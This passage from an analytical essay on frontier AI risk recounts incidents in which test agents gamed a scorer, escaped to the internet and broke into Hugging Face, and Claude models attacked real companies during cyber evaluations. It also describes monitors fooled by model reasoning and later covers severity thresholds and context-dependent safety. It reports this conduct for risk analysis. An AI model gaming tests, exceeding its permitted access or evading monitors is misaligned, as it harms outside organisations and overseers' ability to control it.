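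The trouble began in May, during training. OpenAI had given some agents tasks that depended on files they could not reach. One agent left a note on a shared server for software packages, asking whether other agents had the file it needed. Others found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through it.

People saw parts of this at the time. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents that were using the server in this way during an ExploitGym run. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.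 Its leaders still did not understand what the agents had been doing together.

The agents had a new message board the next day. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings and reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents had worked out a general way to derive the test's answers without solving the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers that came from cheating, so they spent days trying to fool it. Some ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the others.

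The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined it. The most common reason they gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked. They ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

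Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to autonomous AI agents but could not name the model behind them. It described an attack log of more than 17,000 events. The company had found no tampering with the public models or datasets. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the two events a day later. The agents gained nothing from their effort, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never ran the check they were trying to get around.

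The incident shows how greater ability can make a small human error more harmful. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A weak model would have failed at such a task and stopped without harming anyone. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that those allowed more reasoning were more likely to end up on the message board. Training had made this worse by sometimes rewarding agents that got around their restrictions.

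OpenAI also ran these tests without its existing monitors, which read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In later experiments, the software and instructions that accompany OpenAI's public products cut the tendency to attack outside systems more than 100-fold. In terms of the formula, OpenAI had tested a very capable system under conditions that raised both its error rate and the share of errors missed.

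### What Anthropic found in its own tests

After the breach, Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had attacked real organisations during its own cybersecurity tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic claims only that the models could have obtained internet access in the 141,006 runs it reviewed, although Mowshowitz wrote that they had open access in all of them. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the rate among runs that actually reached the internet could be far higher.

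In each case, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name instead. It obtained several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry for an invented company to install. The package was available for less than an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security firm, and Mythos 5 used the firm's stolen credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

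Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed anything. Anthropic's search also missed an incident in which an early version of Opus 4.6 attacked real systems in January. Anthropic discovered it in August in another set of transcripts of sessions with internet access. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and reported in September that it had found no further cases as serious.

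Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the incidents. One that reviews actions afterwards flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was a simulation. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Unlike this monitor, Bainbridge's operators missed faults because they were bored or out of practice.

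To compare models, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise that had no permitted solution. Opus 4.6 did something severely harmful in 21% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 39% and Mythos 5 in 82%. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. These rates probably exaggerate how often such actions would occur in ordinary use, since the simulation adapts to provoke them. In every harmful run, the model also believed, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. Still, the results do not suggest that errors decline smoothly as capability grows.

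A choice Anthropic made in training partly explains this. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked a task, and another without them. Staff found the second version much more usable. Anthropic released it, but now thinks that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. A model that gives up easily is annoying to work with, so commercial pressure may push developers towards the persistence that caused trouble in these tests.

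### Accident or misalignment?

Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI had "accidentally exploited" Hugging Face. OpenAI called the agents' actions "unintended" and a "byproduct" of trying to solve the tests, but also "misaligned behavior". The break-in can be both accidental and misaligned because nobody at OpenAI wanted it, but the agents carried it out on purpose, as a step towards cheating.

An accident is harm that nobody intended, so the break-in was not one. The server outage on 4 July was an accident, because the agents were using the server to talk to one another and had no reason to want it down. The harm to the security firm is harder to classify, because Mythos 5 didn't know the firm existed but had deliberately set a trap that anyone could walk into.

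Another possible test is what the system knew. The web page *Risk Areas* defines a mistake as harm that an AI causes without realising it, and misalignment as an AI taking actions that it knows its developer did not intend. By that test, at least some of OpenAI's agents were misaligned. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, but carried on because of its goal. Others read the message board, concluded that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

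| Case | What the model was after | What its reasoning showed | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Credit on a test | Some recognised that the attack was probably unauthorised | Misalignment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The hidden information | It knew that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target | Recklessness |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The hidden information | It insisted on a simulation despite strong evidence | Recklessness and biased reasoning |
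| Anthropic's research model | The hidden information | It misread its tests of whether the internet was real, then stopped | Nearest to an accident |

In July, Anthropic thought these cases were "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it called the behaviour misaligned. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Even the research model's behaviour looks worse after these reruns, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points.

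So an event can move from one category to the other without any new harm, just because investigators learn more about the model's reasoning. Recklessness is hard to classify because a reckless driver isn't trying to hit anyone, but we don't usually call the crash a mere accident. The choice of category doesn't affect an estimate of total harm, as long as somebody counts each reckless action once, but it does matter for prevention. Better isolation would have stopped all of Anthropic's incidents whatever the models' motives, whereas training a model to respect limits would do little about good-faith errors.

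In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic defines a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This definition excludes honest mistakes. Mowshowitz objects that most of the harm at OpenAI was incidental, including damage to the training process itself, and that incidental damage to safety research can be as bad as sabotage. Mowshowitz also cites Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who pointed out that an AI could carelessly create a misaligned successor without being misaligned itself.

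The complaint is only partly right. The August definitions count harm from misaligned computation "whether or not the harm is intended", so they can cover an agent that does damage while pursuing another goal. An Anthropic risk document from April or earlier had also already excluded "honest mistakes", while keeping side effects of misaligned actions. But February's version covered an honest mistake that ruined a safety experiment, and August's has no obvious place for one, because its other priority categories are automated research and chemical and biological weapons.

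It is reasonable to treat mistakes separately from sabotage, since they call for different remedies, but a definition of danger that leaves them out could omit most of the problem. Suppose that models run 10,000 safety experiments a year and botch 1% of them, and that people miss half of the botched ones. Fifty wrong results then get through. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that the models are sabotaging the research, in which case they would corrupt 500 results without being caught. The expected number of sabotaged results is 10, so honest mistakes account for five sixths of the expected total. A sabotaged result could do more damage than a mistake, which could fall anywhere, because a saboteur would choose the results that matter most. But it would have to do five times as much damage for the two risks to be equal.

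## How severe must the harm be before a capability counts as dangerous?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any person telling them to. Nobody died, and the known damage was far below a billion dollars. The break-in was the kind of event that can count as a catastrophe under California's law on frontier AI, but it did far too little harm to qualify. Any definition of danger needs a severity floor, the smallest harm that counts as catastrophic. The floors that lawmakers and companies now use range from about 50 deaths to threats to human existence, so the same model can be past the upper limit for safe AI under a low floor and well below it under a high one.

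### The floors now in use

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

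The words "single incident" exclude harm spread across many separate incidents, even if the total is large. If a model helped criminals cheat a million people out of $5,000 each in separate frauds, the victims would lose $5 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the threshold. The law also excludes harm from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

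According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the RAISE Act, as amended in December 2025, has the same definition. The amendments also removed wording that required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

OpenAI's floor is much higher. Its Preparedness Framework reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The EU's AI Act has no numerical floor and doesn't require deaths. It defines a systemic risk as one with a significant impact on the EU market, because of a model's reach or its foreseeable effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

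Anthropic sets the highest bar. The April 2026 version of its scaling policy uses "catastrophic" for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic uses the word in its ordinary sense and addresses legal definitions like California's in separate documents.

But Anthropic recommends a lower threshold for everyone else. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), a proposal published in June 2026 and written mainly for the US federal government, recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. The difference is defensible because most of the proposed duties are fairly light, such as testing models and publishing the results. However, the proposal also includes options for a government agency to restrict models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards. If Congress chose those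 options, the government could restrict a model over a harm too small to count as catastrophic under Anthropic's own policy.

| Definition | Floor | Does hacking count? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Mainly when no human meaningfully oversees the model |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes |
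| EU, "systemic risk" | No number | Yes |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Existential threats, destabilisation of global systems | Not as a threat of its own |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | In line with SB 53 | Yes |

None of these definitions gives a probability. In the formula for the upper edge, they set the severity floor *s*, more or less precisely, but not the tolerance *t*. A "foreseeable and material" risk of 50 deaths could mean a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand.

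### How the floor moves the edge

Suppose a model at level 60 on the invented scale has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster with at least 50 deaths, and that this chance is inversely proportional to the minimum number of deaths. Its yearly chance of contributing to a disaster with at least 5,000 deaths is then 0.01%. If the tolerance is 0.1% a year, the model is too risky under a 50-death floor but allowed under a 5,000-death floor.

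Suppose these chances double with every 5 points of capability, as in the first worked example. A tenfold change in risk then corresponds to about 17 points. The upper edge is at 43 with the 50-death floor and at 77 with the 5,000-death floor. If systems become useful at level 50, the useful-but-safe range is 27 points wide with the 5,000-death floor, and there is no such range with the 50-death floor.

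The result depends heavily on how quickly large disasters become less likely than small ones. A simple formula for this is:

P(at least *s* deaths) = P(at least 50 deaths) × (50/*s*)^*a*

When *a* is 1, the chance is inversely proportional to size. A smaller *a* gives the distribution a fatter tail, so huge disasters are less rare relative to modest ones.

| Value of *a* | Yearly chance of at least 5,000 deaths at level 60 | Edge with the 5,000-death floor | Width of range |
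|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 77 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 60 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.32% | 52 | 2 |

With the 50-death floor, the edge is 43 in every row. Raising the floor a hundredfold raises the edge by 33 points when *a* is 1, but by only 8 when *a* is 0.25. If every disaster that killed 50 people went on to kill millions, the choice between these floors would not affect the edge.

Different weapons probably have different tails. The toll of a chemical attack depends on how much of the chemical the attacker has, but a contagious pathogen that can infect 50 people may well be able to infect 5,000. Raising the floor therefore loosens the limit on chemistry much more than the limit on pandemic biology. The tail may also get fatter if better models help people design worse pathogens, and in that case even an edge of 77 would be too high.

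### Hacking as a test case

Large cyberattacks usually cause financial damage rather than deaths, and the thresholds for severe harm differ most in how much financial damage they require. NotPetya, malicious software that spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets in 2017, did about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate. That is ten times California's $1 billion threshold, but at most a twentieth of OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions" of dollars, if that phrase means at least $200 billion.

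For some harms, California's definition depends on human oversight as well as how severe they are. It covers cyberattacks only when no human meaningfully oversees the model, so NotPetya would probably fall outside it even if the people behind the attack had used an AI model to help write it. A gang that used a model to steal $5 billion would be outside it for the same reason. Human direction would make no difference if the gang used the model to make a nerve agent.

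Other definitions require less harm before a hacking capability counts as dangerous. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a list of red lines that Western and Chinese scientists agreed on in 2024. One of them would forbid any AI system that can, by itself, carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for hacking. According to its February 2026 Risk Report, the company prioritizes threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood and in which AI has a clear role beyond what other technologies already make possible. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or have done little damage, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. It gives more weight to threats that come with little warning, because people can't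 respond to them as they develop. Anthropic argues that concentrating on a few risks produces better safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin".

By these criteria, hacking is a borderline case. Attacks happen often, so defenders get plenty of warning about new methods, and no attack so far has destabilised the world. But AI's role in hacking is much clearer than its role in biological attacks, which are also rare. Biology stays on the list because its worst case is much worse. Mowshowitz understands the argument that hacking is "insufficiently catastrophic" by itself, but he finds it odd to exclude hacking from the core threats and thinks that companies have to deal with it in practice.

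A high severity floor doesn't automatically exclude hacking. OpenAI's floor is far above California's, but OpenAI still tracks hacking closely, presumably because it thinks an attack on power grids or banks could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's policy covers some hacking indirectly, as sabotage. For example, a model that planted security flaws in a government's software could make a later catastrophe more likely. The policy leaves out hacking that does its damage directly, by stealing money or shutting down hospitals.

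Anthropic guards against hacking even though its scaling policy leaves it out. A Threat Intelligence team tracks how attackers use AI, and *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extended the company's safeguards to new ways of breaking widely used encryption. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. Dario Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. So a risk below the company's severity floor delayed a release. But because the policy has no threshold for hacking, outsiders cannot tell from it in advance what level of ability should cause such a delay.

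### Should developers limit the risk itself?

Frontier safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds. A risk threshold is more direct because it limits the probability and size of the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for risk thresholds by comparing AI with industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

A capability is only a stand-in for the risk of harm. A model might know a lot of virology and still be safe to release if no malicious person can use it, or if society is well prepared for an outbreak. Koessler and colleagues point out that developers may set their thresholds too low if they consider only whether a capability could cause disaster, and not how likely it is to do so.

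Risk thresholds also put different dangers in the same units. With separate capability thresholds for biology and hacking, a company might accept a 0.01% chance of 1,000 deaths from one and a 1% chance from the other without noticing. If a company states its limit before it estimates the risk, it can't decide afterwards that whatever estimate it gets is acceptable. A regulator that sets such a limit can let companies find the cheapest way to meet it, instead of requiring safeguards that may soon be out of date.

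The main difficulty is that nobody can estimate these risks well. There have been few AI disasters to learn from. Even ten years without one would show only, with 95% confidence, that the yearly chance is no higher than 26%, which is far too high to confirm that a tolerance of 0.1% is being met. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

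Estimators therefore have to break a disaster into steps and judge each one. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving the steps of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, to different assessors, so that no one can easily manipulate the combined estimate. But the errors still compound. Suppose there are five steps and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, the combined estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 12. If every estimate is off by a factor of three in the same direction, the combined estimate is wrong by a factor of 243.

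Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then model how a capability could lead to a disaster, work out the level of capability at which the risk becomes too high, and make that level its capability threshold. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on the capability threshold, because testing a model is easier than estimating a risk. For now, risk thresholds would inform these decisions but not determine them.

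This is sensible, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. A twelvefold error in the risk estimate equals about 18 points on the invented scale. A company could show precisely that its model scores below a threshold of 60 when the right threshold might be anywhere from 42 to 78. The test result would look much more reliable than the judgement behind the threshold. Writing down the risk threshold would at least let outsiders see that judgement and challenge it.

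### What level of risk do other industries accept?

Other industries state their limits in numbers, but those limits vary widely. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should be at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, under which a yearly chance above 0.01% of an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 100,000 times stricter for accidents with the same death toll.

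If *a* is 1, the model at level 60 has a 0.05% yearly chance of contributing to at least 1,000 deaths. That is five times the British limit and 500,000 times the Swiss one. The gap between the two limits corresponds to more than 80 points on the invented scale, so the choice of tolerance can matter even more than the choice of floor. Neither limit transfers directly to AI, since each covers a particular activity whose benefits may be much smaller than AI's. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, which would mean deciding how to weigh scientific progress against deaths.

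Instead of relying on a single floor, some regulators plot the number of deaths against the yearly frequency of accidents at least that deadly, and require the risk to stay below a sloping line. Suppose the line allows a 0.1% chance of at least 50 deaths and a 0.001% chance of at least 5,000. If *a* is 1, the model at level 60 exceeds the line by a factor of ten at both points, so choosing a different floor wouldn't get it approved. If the tail is fatter, the largest disasters determine the edge. Karnofsky's damage criterion for tripwires was a rough version of this, since it required a lower probability for greater damage.

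### What the experts in one survey thought

Schuett and colleagues asked experts about thresholds in the autumn of 2024. The 166 participants, out of 379 people invited, came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

Participants agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about releasing a model, with an average score of 1.22. But the average was exactly 0 when they were asked whether a strict rule should bar the release of any model over a risk threshold. They also agreed that reliable ways of estimating the risks are lacking (1.23) and that companies may play down risks to stay under a limit (1.44). These views are reasonably consistent, because an unreliable number can be worth considering and still be a poor basis for an automatic ban, especially if it comes from the company that wants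 to release the model.

Participants only mildly supported using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds (0.56), the main use of risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues recommend. On a similar statement, that a capability threshold should mark the point where the risk is probably unacceptable, people outside the private sector averaged about 0.7, while those in it averaged slightly below zero. Companies may have practical reasons for this, but a capability threshold that isn't based on a stated risk is also easier to change.

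The experts wanted separate risk thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22), and rejected a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67). They also favoured a middle zone between acceptable and unacceptable risk, where companies would have to add safeguards unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90). But none of the statements covered how many deaths should count as a catastrophe.

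The survey is weak support for thresholds in general, because the researchers never directly asked whether thresholds are a good idea and admit that their questions may have implied that they are. Jonas Schuett also co-wrote the paper that recommends risk thresholds. The answers are more useful for showing where people who had thought about the subject were unsure, though they date from when models were far weaker.

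### Low floors and high floors

A low floor gives earlier warning. In the example, a developer with the 50-death floor would have to act at level 43, while one with the 5,000-death floor could wait until level 77. But acting earlier could mean losing whatever people could have done with the systems in between, which might include most of the safety research the range was meant to allow. The loss is small if a developer that reaches its floor only has to assess the risk and publish the result, as under SB 53, but it could be large if the developer has to stop.

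A high floor lets a developer concentrate on the worst dangers, but how much expected harm it excludes depends on the tail exponent, *a*. Suppose that disasters can kill anywhere from 50 people to 5 billion. If *a* is 0.5, disasters with fewer than 5,000 deaths account for less than 0.1% of the expected deaths, so a 5,000-death floor excludes almost none of the expected harm. If *a* is 1, these smaller disasters account for a quarter of the expected deaths. If *a* is 2, large disasters are very rare and the smaller ones account for 99%.

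Anthropic's high bar is easy to defend for pandemics, where the largest disasters probably cause most of the harm, but harder to defend for hacking. If the damage from hacking has a fat tail, hacking could be catastrophic and belongs among the core threats. If the tail is thin, most of the damage comes from attacks below the bar, and the company needs another way to limit them. Anthropic has separate safeguards against hacking that do this, but it can change them more freely than a commitment in its scaling policy.

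High floors also make it harder to learn how often severe harm will occur. Suppose that AI systems cause 100 incidents in one year that each cost at least $1 million. If 10 of those cost at least $10 million, and the number keeps falling by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in cost, an incident costing at least $1 billion should happen about once in ten years. If 32 of them cost at least $10 million, there should be about three such incidents every year. Someone who recorded the small incidents could tell these two cases apart within a year or two, long before someone who counted only the disasters that destabilise the world. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm for this reason.

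Lowering the severity floor to include more cases works much better for hacking than for biology. Hackers cause damage of every size, so small incidents provide some evidence about large ones, at least until a new capability changes the pattern. Biological attacks are so rare that even a very low floor would yield few cases.

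## Is danger a property of the model or of the setting it is used in?

A severity floor sets how much harm counts as catastrophic. Whether a model is likely to do that much harm also depends on who uses it, for what, and with which safeguards. But most capability thresholds describe only the model. A threshold such as "can significantly help someone with a science degree make a weapon" applies equally to a model that anyone can download and one that only ten vetted researchers can use.

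The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying a context. They thought the assumption that safety is a property of the model was behind a lot of safety work, including companies' testing of models before release and policymakers' search for an amount of training computation above which a model becomes risky.

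### What a model can't see in a phishing email

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The sender might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file, but an honest manager could send the same words. The harm is in the file, which the person asking a model to write the email doesn't have to show it. To avoid ever writing a phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write emails, including ordinary marketing.

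Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in bioterrorism and disinformation. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general, and someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context later. They cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. Neither attacker has to trick the model into breaking its rules, so better refusal training wouldn't stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model, at the places where attackers use what it produces. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

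They also think a company can identify misusers afterwards more easily than a model can refuse them at the time, because by then an account may have made hundreds of requests. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask for persuasive emails is a phisher, and phishers' requests contain invented deadlines twice as often as other people's. One request with an invented deadline raises the chance that the person is a phisher only to about one in 500. But if ten independent requests from the same account all contain invented deadlines, the chance is about one in two.

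In 2024, companies published too little for anyone to tell how well such monitoring worked. They now publish more. In its threat intelligence report of September 2026, Anthropic describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to measure how much AI added to the attackers' speed, scale and depth. But these are cases that Anthropic caught, so they can't show how many it missed.

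Some failures happen because users can bypass a model's safety training, rather than because the model lacks context. For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, reporters bypassed the safety training of popular chatbots and got help with a simulated scam aimed at older people, including advice on the best time of day to send the emails. Better training might fix that, but it wouldn't help a model that receives only an innocent-looking request.

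### When is it worth refusing everyone?

Narayanan and Kapoor allow two exceptions within misuse, where the content is a problem however it is used: sexual images of children, and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally listed a third, intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew it because a model can't determine whether the subject consented. They still think it is worthwhile for developers to refuse all requests for nudes, though refusing all requests for emails would be hard to justify.

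This correction, which they made in a footnote, limits their argument quite a lot. If a model can't tell good requests from bad ones, it doesn't follow that it should answer them all. Let *q* be the share of requests in some category that are malicious, *h* the expected harm from answering a malicious one, and *b* the benefit of answering a legitimate one. Refusing the whole category is worthwhile if:

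*q* × *h* > (1 − *q*) × *b*

Suppose one email request in 1,000 is malicious and leads to $50 of harm on average, while each legitimate email is worth $1. Refusing all 1,000 requests prevents $50 of harm and gives up $999 of benefit. Now suppose one advanced virology question in a million comes from an attacker, and answering it adds a 0.01% chance of a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion. Answering all million questions then causes $1 billion of expected harm, while refusing them gives up only about $100 million if each legitimate answer is worth $100. So a blanket refusal can make sense for rare but enormous harms, even if almost everyone who asks is honest. This assumes the attacker can't get the same help elsewhere.

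Cullen O'Keefe replied to the essay in May 2024 with a post in *Jural Networks* called "AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property". He argues that people can sometimes improve safety by changing the model itself, while in other cases it is better to change the system around the model or how people deploy it. He thinks a blanket rule against either approach is unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that testing and aligning models is still useful. They are mainly asking what determines whether harm occurs, and O'Keefe is asking where to act. These positions are compatible because changing a model can reduce the risk of harm even when that risk depends heavily on the setting.

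Open-weight models offer the strongest support for O'Keefe's view, since the developer can't monitor users or keep its safeguards in place. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* describes research with Anthropic on training a model so that dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, is in separate compartments that a developer can remove before release. If this works, the model will lack that knowledge in every setting, even when honest virologists use it, unless someone trains it back in.

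The argument from missing context has also weakened since 2024, because AI agents now do whole projects. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has the entire scheme in its context. A careful attacker can still hide the scheme by dividing the work among several accounts or models.

### Accidents and takeover

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents. That is true of the part about hidden intentions, since nobody intends an accident. But the conclusion that safety depends on the setting may matter even more for accidents, and engineers in older industries have treated safety this way for decades.

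*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the traditional approach "downstream" safety. Engineers start with a particular use, identify the hazards, and work out which failures could cause them. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to disable the robot before they start work. "Upstream" safety is the newer work on general models, which mostly looks at what a model can do before anyone has chosen a use for it.

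Engineers sometimes try to analyse a part without knowing how people will use it. One of the paper's authors advised on an electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit a motor to each wheel, to the back axle and each front wheel, or only at the back. Analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual design, and a general AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

Whether a model's safeguards fail too often also depends on how the model is used, McDermid and colleagues say. Downstream engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million operations, while attempts to get around a model's safeguards can succeed tens of percent of the time. If 20% of attempts get past the model and the target is one in a million, the rest of the system has to stop all but one in 200,000 of those. Several extra layers of protection might achieve that, but not if they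 fail on the same cases, as two filters built on the same model or training data may.

In a July draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) describes the current best practice as assuming that a model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. This applies even when nobody is attacking the system, because models are unpredictable. Claude Mythos 5's attack on real systems during a test supports the advice, since better isolation would have prevented it. But the model mattered too, because other models did severe harm much less often than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulation of the test. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes Anthropic's account, in which the model recognised that publishing its package would be an attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that the environment wasn't real.

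In a takeover, the harmful purpose belongs to the AI system itself, not to a user who hides it. The setting still matters because it determines how much access the system has and what countermeasures it faces, and it may even affect the system's motives. Anthropic's August Risk Report defines misalignment as a property of a computation "in a given context", and distinguishes pervasive misalignment from the kind that appears only in certain situations. Mowshowitz doubts that the second kind is much less dangerous. Such misalignment could appear when the model is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it has a lot to gain.

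The same report breaks down the risk from each kind of misalignment:

Risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

If safeguards prevent 95% of the harm at one company and 50% at another, the second company runs ten times the risk with the same model. Mowshowitz rightly calls this kind of formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition but useful only if someone can measure the terms. The terms also affect one another, because a capable enough system could weaken the safeguards itself. OpenAI's test agents, for example, found a way out of their restricted environment and onto the internet. When a system can break out, people no longer fully control its setting, so the model's own abilities and motives probably matter more for takeover than for ordinary misuse.

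### Marginal risk and the ratchet

If harm depends on the setting, it also depends on which other models and tools are available. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend assessing marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Using a framework they had developed with others, they found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk in the creation of nonconsensual intimate images. Low estimates of marginal risk can quickly become outdated. The finding about software flaws dates from early 2024 and is weak evidence about today's models, which are much better at hacking.

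Marginal risk depends on the baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list several possible baselines, including human performance, the models of some past year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They worry about using a competitor's model. At least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this baseline in some form: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must say publicly what it is doing and remain more protective than the rival.

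The reasoning seems sensible, since strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can use another. But whether it holds depends on the kind of harm. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe without safeguards and a 0.1% chance with them. Assume also that all attackers use the least protected model, so it accounts for all the risk of misuse, while each model is a separate source of risk for loss of control.

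| Safeguards | Yearly risk from misuse | Yearly risk from loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| All five companies keep them | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| One company drops them | 1% | 1.4% |
| All five companies drop them | 1% | 4.9% |

After one company drops its safeguards, the other four can drop theirs without adding to the risk from misuse. But if they do, the risk of losing control more than triples. The risk of accidents rises similarly, because more people would be using poorly protected models.

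Even for misuse, the assumptions are doubtful. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know which model is least protected, may find it hard to switch, or may get more from two models together than from either one alone. A company would also have to confirm that its rival's model is as capable and less well protected. This would be hard because companies struggle to assess even their own models and don't reveal all their safeguards to one another.

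If all five companies have dropped their safeguards, as in the bottom row of the table, no company can reduce the risk of misuse by restoring only its own, because attackers will use the other four models. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds nothing to the risk, although the five could cut it by nine tenths if they restored their safeguards together. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some places would still hold every owner liable.

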